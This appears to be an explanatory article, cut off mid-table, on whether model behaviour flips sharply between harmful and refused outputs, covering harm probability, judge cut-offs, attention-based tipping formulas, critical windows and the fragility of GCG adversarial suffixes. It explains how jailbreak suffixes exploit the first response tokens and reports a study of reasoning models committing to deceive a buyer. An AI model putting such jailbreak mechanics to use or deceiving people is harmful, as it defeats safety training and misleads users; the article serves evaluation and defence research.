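# Are harmful and benign model outputs separated by sharp tipping points?

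## What counts as a tipping point in a model's behaviour

Companies train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, to refuse dangerous requests, and the training usually works. But a model may refuse a request and then comply when a few characters, words or examples in the prompt change. Perhaps there is a sharp boundary between harmful and harmless behaviour, so that a small change can turn a safe prompt into a thoroughly unsafe one. Or perhaps the chance of a harmful answer rises gradually, if steeply, as the prompt changes, and the boundary comes from how people score the answers. The difference matters to testers because a test result is a better guide to how a model will respond to similar prompts if the change is gradual.

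Before choosing between these readings, one has to specify what flips and how to measure the size of the change that flipped it.

### From tokens to refusals

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling, the same prompt can produce different responses.

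A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying the softmax, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores. In the textbook's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At the limit of zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

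Jurafsky and Martin divide training into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, developers show it two responses to the same prompt and train it to be more likely to produce the one people preferred. In the textbook's example, which is about a financial crime, the preferred response declines to help and the rejected one starts to explain.

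Safety training of this sort makes a refusal, a response in which the model declines, far more likely after a dangerous request. Other responses remain possible because the softmax never outputs exactly zero. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to produce output it was trained to refuse. To tell whether a jailbreak worked, researchers use a judge, a person or (more often) another model that labels each response harmful or harmless. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that yield a response the judge labels harmful, or the share of requests for which at least one of a set number of attempts does.

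### Harm probability

For a given model, temperature and judge, the harm probability p(x) of a prompt x is the probability that h(Y) = 1, where Y is a sampled response and h(Y) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this quantity query risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) had earlier defined a more general version, in which h can take any value from 0 to 1, in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They criticised standard tests for relying on a single greedy answer, a point estimate that leaves the rest of the output distribution unexamined.

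A tipping point is a place where the harm probability p(x) changes a lot when x changes a little. Seeing the output flip once is weak evidence of a tipping point. Suppose two versions of a prompt, with and without a comma, both have a harm probability of 0.3. A tester who tries each version once will see a refusal followed by a harmful answer 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3), and may well conclude that the comma caused the change.

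### Why "discontinuous" needs a distance

Whether a model has a tipping point depends on how sharply harm probability changes, measured as the change per unit of change in the prompt under a stated measure of distance. Asking whether harm probability is continuous doesn't help, because prompts are discrete strings of tokens and every function on a set of isolated points is continuous. A function is called Lipschitz if some constant L caps its rate of change everywhere, so that the harm probabilities p(x) and p(x′) of two prompts never differ by more than L times the distance between x and x′. If L is small, a slight change to the prompt can change harm probability only slightly, whereas a very large L allows the abrupt change that most people would call a tipping point.

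Whether a change in behaviour counts as a tipping point depends heavily on how distance is measured. Researchers can count character or token edits, assess how far the meaning has moved, or measure the gap between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. For prompts that contain worked examples, called shots, the natural unit is one more shot. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also measure how far its activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs, have moved.

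These measures give different results. Inserting "not" into a sentence changes only a few characters but greatly changes the meaning, so a flip in the model's behaviour is sharp by character count but unsurprising given the new meaning. Two paraphrases may share hardly any words yet mean the same thing. A flip between paraphrases is more troubling because the model is responding differently to the same request.

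Some results do establish continuity, each for a particular measure of distance. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) proved a continuity theorem for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They measured the distance between two prompts of equal length as the share of tokens that differ. For any tolerance ε, there is a share δ such that changing at most that share of the tokens, while keeping the last token the same, shifts the next-token probabilities by at most ε. The same δ works for prompts of every length. The theorem assumes that the numbers encoding each token's position are bounded, which they consider true of most modern models. In one test, they changed one symbol at random in a prompt ending in 190 zeros and repeated this 100 times. The predicted next token did not change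 in any of the models they tried.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If δ for some model is 1%, the theorem doesn't cover any change to a 50-token prompt, because changing one token changes 2% of the prompt. It applies only to the next token, not to a whole response. It also excludes changes to the last token, and Pasten and colleagues found models most sensitive to changes near the end of the sequence.

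*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) makes a similar case with embeddings. Its experiments made small random changes to the embeddings of mathematics, science and coding prompts, then measured how much the next-token probabilities and the likelihood of the model's original continuation changed. It also reports that minor edits and paraphrases change next-token probabilities only modestly. None of those prompts tested refusals, though, and a modest shift may matter more when the next token determines whether the model apologises or answers.

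In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each prompt on two scales from 0 to 1: how indirectly it frames its request, and how much authority the speaker claims. They state that their claims about smoothness apply to positions on those scales or in an embedding space, and not to token edits.

### Log-odds and a path of twenty edits

Probabilities are awkward for describing slopes because they squash up against 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability p, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), has no such limits. Even odds give a log-odds of 0. Going from one in ten million to one in a thousand adds about 9 to the log-odds and only 0.001 to the probability, so a change that looks flat on one scale is enormous on the other. (Angell and colleagues estimated a shift of that size for one reworded request.)

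Log-odds are also the scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to model examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's activations as terms in the same sum of log-odds. When such a sum rises in a straight line, the probability follows an S-shaped curve.

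In an invented example, a request's log-odds of harm start at −4 and rise by 0.4 with each of twenty edits, ending at +4. The table shows how the harm probability changes over these edits, along with two verdicts that a tester might compute from repeated samples.

| Edits made | Log-odds | Harm probability | Chance that most of 101 samples are harmful | Chance that at least one of 100 samples is harmful |
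|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.018 | under 0.001 | 0.84 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 0.119 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 0.310 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 |
| 9 | −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.02 | over 0.999 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | over 0.999 |
| 11 | +0.4 | 0.599 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |
| 12 | +0.8 | 0.690 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 15 | +2.0 | 0.881 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 20 | +4.0 | 0.982 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

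The three columns on the right all describe the same model and prompts. The probability of a harmful output rises from near 0 to near 1, but no single edit adds more than about 0.10. This is because the curve's slope is the log-odds step times p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of a quarter of the step when p is one half. A majority vote over many samples, however, switches from "harmless" to "harmful" almost entirely between the ninth and eleventh edits. If a tester instead checks whether any of 100 samples is harmful, the answer is usually yes before the first edit.

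How sharp the change looks also depends on the unit used to measure changes to the request. If someone rewrites the request in two stages of ten edits each, and counts stages, the probability goes from 0.018 to 0.5 to 0.982. If the whole rewrite counts as a single paraphrase, the probability appears to jump from 0.018 to 0.982 in one step.

### Four shapes

Varying the same example gives the four shapes that matter for the evidence on real models.

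- In a cliff, one smallest possible edit adds the whole 8 units of log-odds. Harm probability leaps from 0.018 to 0.982, and no prompt on the path has a value in between.
- In a steep S-curve, the change spreads over several edits but bunches in the middle. At 0.4 per edit, it takes between five and six edits to go from 0.25 to 0.75.
- On a gentle slope, each edit adds perhaps 0.04. The same climb takes 200 edits and none of them adds more than 0.01.
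- On a rugged surface, log-odds go up and down depending on the direction of the edit, and many small harmful pockets lie scattered among safe prompts.

A cliff and a steep S-curve differ only in degree, so the practical test is to sample many responses to each prompt along the path and look for intermediate values. Ruggedness describes a whole neighbourhood, whereas the other three describe a line. Each pocket's edges may be sharp or gradual, and sampling along a smooth path can miss pockets on either side of it.

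Munshi and colleagues divided their two scales into a grid of 625 cells, searched for harmful prompts in each, and defined basins as connected regions where the judges' harm score exceeded 0.5. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, 370 of the 394 cells they filled scored above 0.5, forming a plateau. For GPT-OSS-20B, 146 of 227 did, and these were mixed in with safe cells. GPT-5-Mini had no cells above 0.5.

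The GPT-OSS-20B map is better evidence of where harmful prompts exist than of how sharply harm probability changes from one prompt to the next. The map looks rugged, but the search kept only the most harmful prompt it found in each cell. Neighbouring cells may therefore hold quite different requests, or differ because the search happened to find a more harmful prompt in one of them.

### How scoring turns slopes into cliffs

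The majority vote in the table jumps for a general reason, which is that the output of a threshold changes abruptly when a smooth quantity crosses it. Researchers have debated this effect at length over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. If each token of an answer is right with probability q, and the metric counts the answer as correct only when all L tokens are right, the score is roughly q to the power L. With five tokens, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score from 0.03 to 0.59.

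"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the same arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many tokens were wrong, and the jump in accuracy became a smooth improvement. More test data also showed that small models that had seemed to score zero were doing better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

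Their argument concerned models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to prompts. If a judge finds harm only when a response contains every one of several necessary parts, the chance of a harmful verdict is again the product of the chances of each part. Small samples also mislead in the same way. Ten responses to the unedited prompt in the example above will all be harmless 83% of the time, and a tester could easily record the rate of harm as zero.

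Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it can turn a gradual change in probabilities into a sudden change in output. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses or complies. The log-odds between the two openings are the difference of their logits divided by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.1 each edit in the example adds 4 instead of 0.4, and the rise that took twenty edits now takes two. At zero, refusal switches to compliance in one step. Real responses involve many tokens and will behave less tidily, but greedy results can't show whether the underlying probabilities changed suddenly or gradually. Angell and colleagues got harmful greedy answers from Llama-3.1-8B on 1.6% of 313 requests, while 10,000 samples per request produced at least one harmful answer on 74%. Still, a flip at temperature zero is real for a product that runs at temperature zero.

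Even that switch is less sharp in practice than in theory, because greedy decoding does not always give the same string for the same input. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran harmful prompts through two small open models five times each at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B returned identical text every time for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware probably cause the variation.

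Using a judge to score harm also introduces cut-offs. Angell and colleagues used a judge that gives one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful, so a response whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.75 changes category. GPT-5-Mini's clean map also depends on a cut-off. Its harm scores averaged 0.47 and never went above 0.50, so a cut-off of 0.4 instead of 0.5 would have changed most of the map from safe to harmful.

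Larsen measured how the choice of categories affects the results, using four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. With three labels (refuse, partly comply, comply), 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered that to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. The responses were the same in each case, so changing the categories alone can remove more than half of the apparent flipping.

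Judges are also inconsistent. Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to identical responses for 9 of 154 Qwen prompts, but for only 1 of 643 Llama prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested judges with two equivalent wordings of their instructions. The judge's majority preference between two responses stayed the same on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 7 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. The sample is very small, and the questions concerned preferences, not harm. Still, the added inconsistency fell mostly on questions that were already borderline, which are the kind of case a study of boundaries examines.

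*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six ordinary benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and concluded that rigid answer-matching exaggerates how much a prompt's wording matters, because it marks correct answers wrong when their format is unexpected. A refusal detector that searches for stock phrases could make the same mistake.

One remedy is to use a continuous measure. *Steering to Say No* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, uses a refusal score, which is the log-odds that the first token of the response belongs to a set typical of refusals, such as "Sorry" or "I". The score can show shifts in the tendency to refuse even when the yes-or-no refusal rate stays the same. It is only a proxy, since many helpful answers also begin with "I".

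Some jumps remain even with better metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models trained on addition with different random seeds, replaced exact matching with a continuous error score, and still found that the results formed separate clusters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported transitions but not all, because sharp ones also appear in continuous measures during single training runs. These transitions occur during training, so they don't establish whether behaviour also changes sharply as prompts vary, but they do show that not every sharp change is an artefact of the metric.

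Scoring can also make a sharp change look gradual. Suppose each of 100 requests switches abruptly from benign to harmful output, but one switches after three edits, another after eleven, and so on. The attack success rate across all 100 will rise gradually, even though no individual request changes that way. To judge the shape of a boundary, researchers need to sample each prompt repeatedly and analyse each request separately.

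### Tipping partway through a response

A model's output can tip partway through a response, as well as between one prompt and another. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied responses from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. At each token, they had the model finish the text many times from the likely alternatives. In one factual question, the correct answer stayed the most probable outcome until the 34th token, after which nearly all continuations ended in the same wrong answer. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, use the term "critical windows" for such short stretches, in which some feature of the final output gets settled. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applies a similar method to refusals, regenerating the rest of the response ten times after each sentence of a model's written reasoning.

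A fork of this kind is compatible with any of the four shapes. Suppose a response that opens with compliance ends up harmful 90% of the time, and one that opens with an apology ends up harmful 2% of the time. If an edit to the prompt raises the probability of the compliant opening from 10% to 15%, the prompt's harm probability, averaged over both openings, rises from 10.8% to 15.2%. The slope between the two prompts is gentle, although the fork within each response is as sharp as before.

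## Theories that predict sudden shifts during generation

Researchers have proposed two theories of why a response might tip partway through. Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, attribute tipping to the arithmetic of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to mix information from earlier tokens into the current one. Their formula gives n*, the number of acceptable tokens a model will produce before undesirable ones begin. Li and colleagues instead use probability to ask how much of a response must be in place before only one kind of ending remains likely.

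Both theories describe what happens during a single response. They may also imply a sharp boundary between prompts, depending largely on how the software picks tokens.

### Competition for attention

Attention is computed in units called heads. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) derives its formula for a single head. In the notation of Johnson and Huo's later papers, each token is represented by a vector (a list of numbers), labeled A for the prompt, B for acceptable output and D for undesirable output. The dot product of two vectors, written A·B, is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. It is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions.

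Suppose the response so far consists of n copies of B.

1. The head takes the dot product of the latest token, B, with every token so far, and a softmax turns the results into weights. The prompt gets a weight proportional to exp(A·B), and each copy of B gets one proportional to exp(B·B).
2. The head adds up the token vectors in proportion to these weights. The sum is the context vector c, which is proportional to exp(A·B) A + n exp(B·B) B.
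3. Greedy decoding picks the token whose vector has the largest dot product with c, so D replaces B once c·D exceeds c·B.
4. Substituting for c turns that condition into exp(A·B)(A·D − A·B) + n exp(B·B)(B·D − B·B) > 0.

Solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [(A·B − A·D) / (B·D − B·B)] × exp(A·B − B·B)

The response tips from B to D after n* copies of B, rounded up to a whole number. The numerator of n* measures how strongly the prompt favours B over D, and the denominator measures how strongly each new B favours D over B. A delayed tip occurs only if the prompt favours B and each new B favours D. If the prompt already favours D, the output is undesirable from the start, and if each new B favours B, the output never tips.

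A delayed tip requires B·D to exceed B·B, which can happen only if D is a longer vector than B. Whether D is longer depends on the model's training, and attention alone doesn't guarantee it.

For a prompt of several tokens P₁, P₂ and so on, the general formula adds up their contributions:

n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/τ) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/τ)]

τ is a constant that comes from the size of the head's vectors, not the sampling temperature, and it equals 1 in the simple version above. A token at right angles to both B and D adds nothing to the sum. Johnson and Huo therefore predicted that "please" and "thank you" would barely affect when a response tips.

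### A worked case

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, give an example that is easy to check by hand. Without a coordinate that is zero in all of them, the vectors are A = (0.383, −0.321) for the prompt, B = (0.820, 0) for an acceptable token and D = (0.866, 0.500) for an undesirable one. The dot products are A·B = 0.314, A·D = 0.171, B·B = 0.672 and B·D = 0.710. A·B is 0.143 larger than A·D, so the prompt pulls the output toward B. B·D is 0.038 larger than B·B, so each B pulls the output toward D. With these values, the formula gives about 2.65, which rounds up to 3, so the output is three acceptable tokens followed by undesirable ones.

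The table follows the head step by step. Its last two columns show the chance that D comes next if the software samples between B and D instead of always picking the one with the larger dot product.

| Copies of B so far | Weight on the prompt | c·D − c·B | Greedy choice | Chance of D at temperature 1 | Chance of D at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.143 | B | 0.464 | under 0.001 |
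| 1 | 0.41 | −0.037 | B | 0.491 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.009 | B | 0.498 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.19 | +0.004 | D | 0.501 | 0.59 |

Inside the head, the gap between D and B changes gradually, by less at each step, and it is tiny when it crosses zero. Under greedy decoding, the output changes completely at that crossing, whereas at temperature 1 the probability of D barely changes. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that a higher temperature broadens the transition. Real models can have much larger gaps than this toy example, so their transitions may be steep even at ordinary temperatures, but the formula doesn't establish that they are.

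### From one head to a whole model

The formula is exact for the simplified head, and the 2025 *Jekyll-and-Hyde* paper checked it only against that head. A real model has many heads and layers, learned matrices that transform the vectors before a head compares them, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extended the theory to any number of layers. Each layer adds its output to whatever came in, so some of the prompt's vector survives at every later position. In their simplified model, the response tips when the prompt's share of the latest position falls to a critical value:

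critical share = B·(D − B) / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

For the vectors above, this is 0.209. In the table, the weight on the prompt passes that value between the second and third copies of B, so the one-head result is a special case of the new result.

Adding layers delays the tipping point because each layer puts some of the prompt back in. The delay levels off after about five layers if attention concentrates on a few tokens, but it grows without limit if attention spreads evenly over all of them. A value of n* calculated for one head therefore can't be applied directly to a full model, even if the full model still has some kind of threshold. The many-layer derivation also leaves out the multilayer perceptrons and the steps that rescale vectors, and its explicit threshold relies on the assumption that the learned matrices leave vectors unchanged.

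Some experiments suggest that the missing parts of the transformer matter little. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, ran one complete transformer block with 50 sets of random weights. All 50 runs tipped, at step 5.1 on average, compared with step 4 for attention alone. But the attention weights were those of the idealised head with small random changes, so the experiment shows that the result survives mild disturbance but doesn't test weights that a model has learned. Huo and Johnson also removed the multilayer perceptrons and the rescaling from GPT-2 and found that it still tipped into repeating itself. Attention can evidently produce tipping on its own, though repetition is very different from a harmful answer.

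In trained models, much of the effect seems to come from depth. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, tracked how strongly the internal state of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, favoured D over B. On a prompt about whether the Earth is flat, the state slightly favoured B in the early layers, then shifted towards D, and the difference grew to 405 times its early size. On a factual question about the capital of France, it grew only 25 times. They report growth of up to 617 times in other open models and conclude that multiple layers amplify the one-head mechanism. The multiples exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the difference starts close to zero in Pythia-12B.

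Johnson and Huo (2026) found in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* that the formula fails when it uses vectors from the first layer. It requires vectors from the second-to-last layer, by which point the model has done nearly all its processing. The formula therefore mainly shows which kind of output the model's finished internal state is closer to, and explains little about how the model reached that state.

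### Does the formula predict anything new?

*Competition for attention* tested six small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Johnson and Huo asked the models whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each topic, they wrote six good phrases and six bad ones, and averaged each set's vectors to get B and D. They then predicted whether each model would tip immediately or after a delay.

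The formula's predictions were correct for 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Without two borderline cases, they were correct for 15 of 16, or 94%. Always guessing "immediately" would have been correct for 13 of the 18.

Even that comparison overstates the formula's accuracy. Johnson and Huo defined the observed tipping point as the first step at which the text so far has at least as large a dot product with D as with B. They predicted an immediate tip whenever the same inequality held at the first step, so the prediction and the observation are the same calculation, and an immediate case can't count against the formula. If the 13 immediate cases follow this definition, only five combinations tested the formula, and it got three of them right.

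In a separate check, a language model and a human classified 704 generated sentences as good or bad. In 16 of 18 cases, their labels agreed with the dot products about whether undesirable output appeared. Both disagreements involved negation, because "The Earth is not flat" has a vector close to that of "The Earth is flat". This agreement is better evidence that the vectors track meaning, but the bad category included off-topic and garbled sentences, which small models like these readily produce.

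*Fusion-fission forecasts* later added Pythia-12B to the same six models, kept the same three prompts, and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21. If the original 18 results stood, all three predictions for Pythia-12B were correct. None of the seven models is a safety-trained chat model, so the tests don't cover shifts from refusal to compliance. The formula has no parameters fitted to each model, but it depends on the choice of phrases. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases, the range of results for many combinations included both a preference for B and a preference for D.

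Their strongest claim to a successful advance prediction concerns real conversations. In March 2026, Stanford researchers released chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 of the chatbots' turns and found that the share of earlier content that was undesirable was the best predictor of further undesirable content (odds ratio 4.7). An undesirable user message immediately before the chatbot's turn was a weaker predictor (odds ratio 2.7), and conversation length made almost no difference. Johnson and Huo say this ordering follows from the theory they posted eleven months earlier.

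The pattern counts against the idea that chatbots go wrong simply because conversations get long. But a model that tends to continue in the same vein as the conversation so far could also produce it, and a model could have that tendency for many reasons. The regression used message labels and no internal vectors, so, as Johnson and Huo acknowledge, it tests a consequence of the theory but not the geometry.

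### Critical windows

Li and colleagues' theory, which doesn't depend on attention or even on language, divides everything a model might generate into groups, such as stories about cats and stories about dogs. If you delete the last T tokens of a finished cat story and let the model complete it again, the new story will still be about a cat when T is small. When T is large enough to remove every hint of the animal, the new story may well be about a dog. The critical window is the range of T between these two cases.

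Their main theorem concerns a narrow group inside a broader one, for example cat stories inside pet stories. It measures differences by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a small number ε, suppose that deleting T tokens has two effects:

- The remaining openings of cat stories and of pet stories in general are at most ε apart.
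- The remaining openings of pet stories and of all other stories are still at least 1 − ε² apart.

Then the completed stories look almost like fresh samples from the broader group:

TV(p_cat,T , p_pet) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

Here TV is the total variation distance, p_cat,T is the distribution of cat stories after the model completes them again, and p_pet is the distribution of ordinary pet stories. W is the total probability of the other stories divided by that of the pet stories. In words, the deletion erased the fact that the animal was a cat but kept the fact that it was a pet.

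The theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so it covers image generators as well as language models. But this generality limits what it guarantees. Li and colleagues point out that there may be no value of T that satisfies both conditions, in which case the bound is empty. The theorem also does not guarantee that a window is narrow, because the width depends on how quickly the groups diverge.

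They illustrate this by modelling mathematical problem-solving as a random walk. A strong solver steps towards the right answer with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak one with probability 0.5 − Δ. The two become distinguishable over a window whose width is proportional to 1/Δ², however long the solution is. Cutting Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the window a hundred times wider, so the shift is much more gradual.

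At the other extreme, Li and colleagues model jailbreaks as two populations of responses, safe and harmful, that have almost no overlap after the first few tokens because safe responses open with a refusal. Suppose 10% of a model's responses to some prompt are harmful, and each of the first three tokens in a particular response is ten times as common at that point in harmful responses as in safe ones. Each token then multiplies the odds of a harmful ending by ten, from 1:9 to 10:9, 100:9 and 1000:9, so the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.53, 0.92 and 0.99.

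This calculation applies Bayes' rule to the model's own distribution of responses. Each token adds the same 2.3 to the log-odds, much as each example in a prompt adds to a running total in the account by Bigelow and colleagues. The window looks abrupt because each token provides a lot of evidence about which population the response belongs to.

### Testing for critical windows

Li and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to fill in five blanks, each with two options, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja". They cut its answers off at different points and generated 10,000 completions. The chance of getting the original answers back jumped exactly where each choice appeared in the text. This confirms the theory, but the result was almost certain to do so because the word that fills each blank is the answer.

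The researchers also looked for critical windows in ordinary reasoning. They took 400 questions from each of seven mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, cut the responses of three open models at successive fractions of their length, and generated 100 new continuations from each cut. They counted a critical window when the chance of reaching the original answer rose by more than 0.5 from one cut to the next. On the MATH benchmark, 42.2% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B had one, compared with 30.2% for Phi-3-7B and 16.6% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Responses with critical windows were also less accurate, by 73 percentage points for Llama on one set of easy science questions.

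So most MATH responses had no jump of that size. Each cut removed a fraction of the response, so a jump could cover many tokens.

The evidence on deception is similarly mixed. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, placed four open reasoning models in situations where misleading someone would be advantageous, such as selling a car with hidden defects. They fixed the model's written reasoning up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and measured the fraction that ended deceptively. They called a rise in this fraction of more than 0.3 at a single sentence a commitment juncture. These junctures appeared in 58.2% of deceptive traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B but only 16.0% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. On average, the first one came between 57% and 67% of the way through the trace.

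Sudden commitment is thus common in some models and unusual in others, and it needn't come early. Refusals are a special case.

### Why early tokens matter so much for refusals

Refusals tend to begin the same way. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under greedy decoding opened with "I'm sorry, but I". In a demonstration in *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and studying chatbots, "I" had a probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests, while on harmless requests the probability was spread over many different openings. Safety training appears to change a model's behavior almost exclusively in the first few tokens of a response, according to *ShallowDefend* (2026), which cites earlier work by Qi and colleagues.

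Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that safety training mostly changes the opening words of a refusal because language models learn to continue text consistently. Even before safety training, a model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun, so the later words are already likely and training has little to correct there.

They tested the premise on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. Their proof assumes that this probability approaches 1. They treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of that assumption, because they consider about 0.5 already high when so many wordings are possible.

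None of this shows that the model chooses between refusing and complying at the first token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* warns that finding where refusal words become likely does not identify a causal decision point. The prompt may have largely determined the choice before the response begins, and the opening words would then only reflect it.

### From a shift in a response to a boundary between prompts

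Under greedy decoding, a tiny change in the probability of an early token can produce a completely different answer. If a small rewording of the prompt raises the probability of a complying opening from 49.9% to 50.1%, the model switches from refusing to answering in full, because each later token builds on the ones before it.

Under sampling, the same rewording barely changes the probability of harm, because that probability is an average over both openings. If an edit changes only how likely each opening is, and not what tends to follow it, the probability of harm can change by no more than the probability shifted from one opening to the other.

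Sampling therefore produces a sharp boundary only if a small edit shifts a lot of probability from one opening to another, or greatly changes what follows the same opening. Li and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover either case, because it compares responses from one fixed distribution.

In Johnson and Huo's formula, the tipping point moves gradually as the prompt changes. In the worked case, raising the second coordinate of A from −0.321 to −0.25 moves the tipping point from after the third B to after the second. At −0.10 it comes after the first, and at −0.03 the output is undesirable from the start. A judge who reads ten tokens of greedy output would label all four responses harmful, while one who reads only the first token would find a boundary between harmful and benign prompts just below −0.03. The formula takes the prompt's vector as given, so it can't predict how far that vector moves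 when someone changes a few characters of a real prompt.

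## How adversarial suffixes fail when a few characters change

Adversarial suffixes are the clearest examples of small edits that flip a model's behaviour. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish and found by automated search, that makes a model more likely to comply with a request when added to the end of it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG starts with filler text and replaces tokens one at a time, keeping the replacements that most increase the chance that the model begins its response by agreeing to help. This exploits how much the rest of a response depends on its first few tokens.

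There appears to be a tipping point here, because a model that refuses a request may answer it in full when someone adds an adversarial suffix, then refuse again if they mistype part of the suffix.

### Changing a tenth of the suffix

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, ran GCG against two open chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Vicuna (13 billion). The suffixes worked on 51% of requests for Llama 2 and 98% for Vicuna. The researchers then randomly changed the suffixes by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones or replacing one continuous patch. Changing 10% of the characters by insertion or in a patch brought the success rate below 1%. (The caption to their chart gives that result for scattered replacements instead.) The Llama 2 suffixes averaged about 95 characters, so 10% is nine or ten characters.

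They built a defence, SmoothLLM, on this fragility. It makes several copies of each incoming prompt, alters some characters at random in each copy, runs the model on all of them and returns a response that agrees with the majority. To calculate how many copies the defence needs, they assumed that suffixes are k-unstable. A working suffix is k-unstable if replacing some of its characters makes it fail exactly when at least k are replaced. This assumes a sharp tipping point, because the suffix always fails once k characters have changed and never earlier.

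Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, and it can't be literally true. It implies that a string of the same length works only if it is nearly identical to S. But many quite different suffixes can succeed on the same request, as Rajput and Subramanyam (2026) note in *SALSA*, though a search normally returns only one of them.

### Exponential decay

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, checked whether success really drops to zero after some number of changes. They used 500 harmful prompts and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and measured the success rate as they changed more and more characters. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, with k changed characters, they fitted these curves:

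- Scattered changes: success rate = 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
- One continuous patch: success rate = 0.165 e^(−0.112k) + 0.043

As more characters change, the success rate approaches the last number in each formula but never goes below it. The part above that number halves every ln 2 / 0.376 ≈ 1.8 characters changed for scattered changes and every 6.2 for a patch.

| Characters changed | Success rate, scattered | Success rate, one patch |
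|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.5% | 20.8% |
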